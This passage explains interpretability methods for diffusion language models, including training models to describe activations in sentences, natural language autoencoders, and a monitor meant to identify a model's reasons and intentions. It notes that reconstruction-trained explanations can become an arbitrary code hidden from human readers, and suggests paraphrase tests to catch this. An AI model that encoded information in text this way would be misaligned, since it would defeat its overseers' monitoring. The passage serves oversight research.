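Lists of tokens may be too crude to describe vectors that represent a plan or a comparison. Newer methods train a language model to describe a network's activations (its internal vectors) in full sentences.

The closest application to continuous diffusion so far is in image generation. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a model to answer open-ended questions about a picture while an image generator is still producing it. The model could effectively describe the final image from activations at early denoising steps. They also used it to steer the generator towards chosen attributes, which suggests that it had detected information the generator uses. A similar tool could describe what ELF's partly denoised vectors represent before they are converted into words, though a monitor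 for text would have to identify reasons and intentions as well as content.

Engels and colleagues propose trying such methods on DiffusionGemma. One candidate is the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text and is trained so that the activations can be reconstructed from that text. The researchers struggled to get the logit lens to work inside the network's layers, although it works on the vectors passed between denoising steps.

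Sheffield and colleagues explain that a fluent translation might still mislead, because training that rewards only accurate reconstruction can turn the text into an arbitrary code that looks like an explanation. Researchers could test for this by paraphrasing the text and checking whether the reconstruction still works, much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest for chains of thought. If a paraphrase with the same meaning destroys the reconstruction, the information was not in the meaning that a human reader would see.
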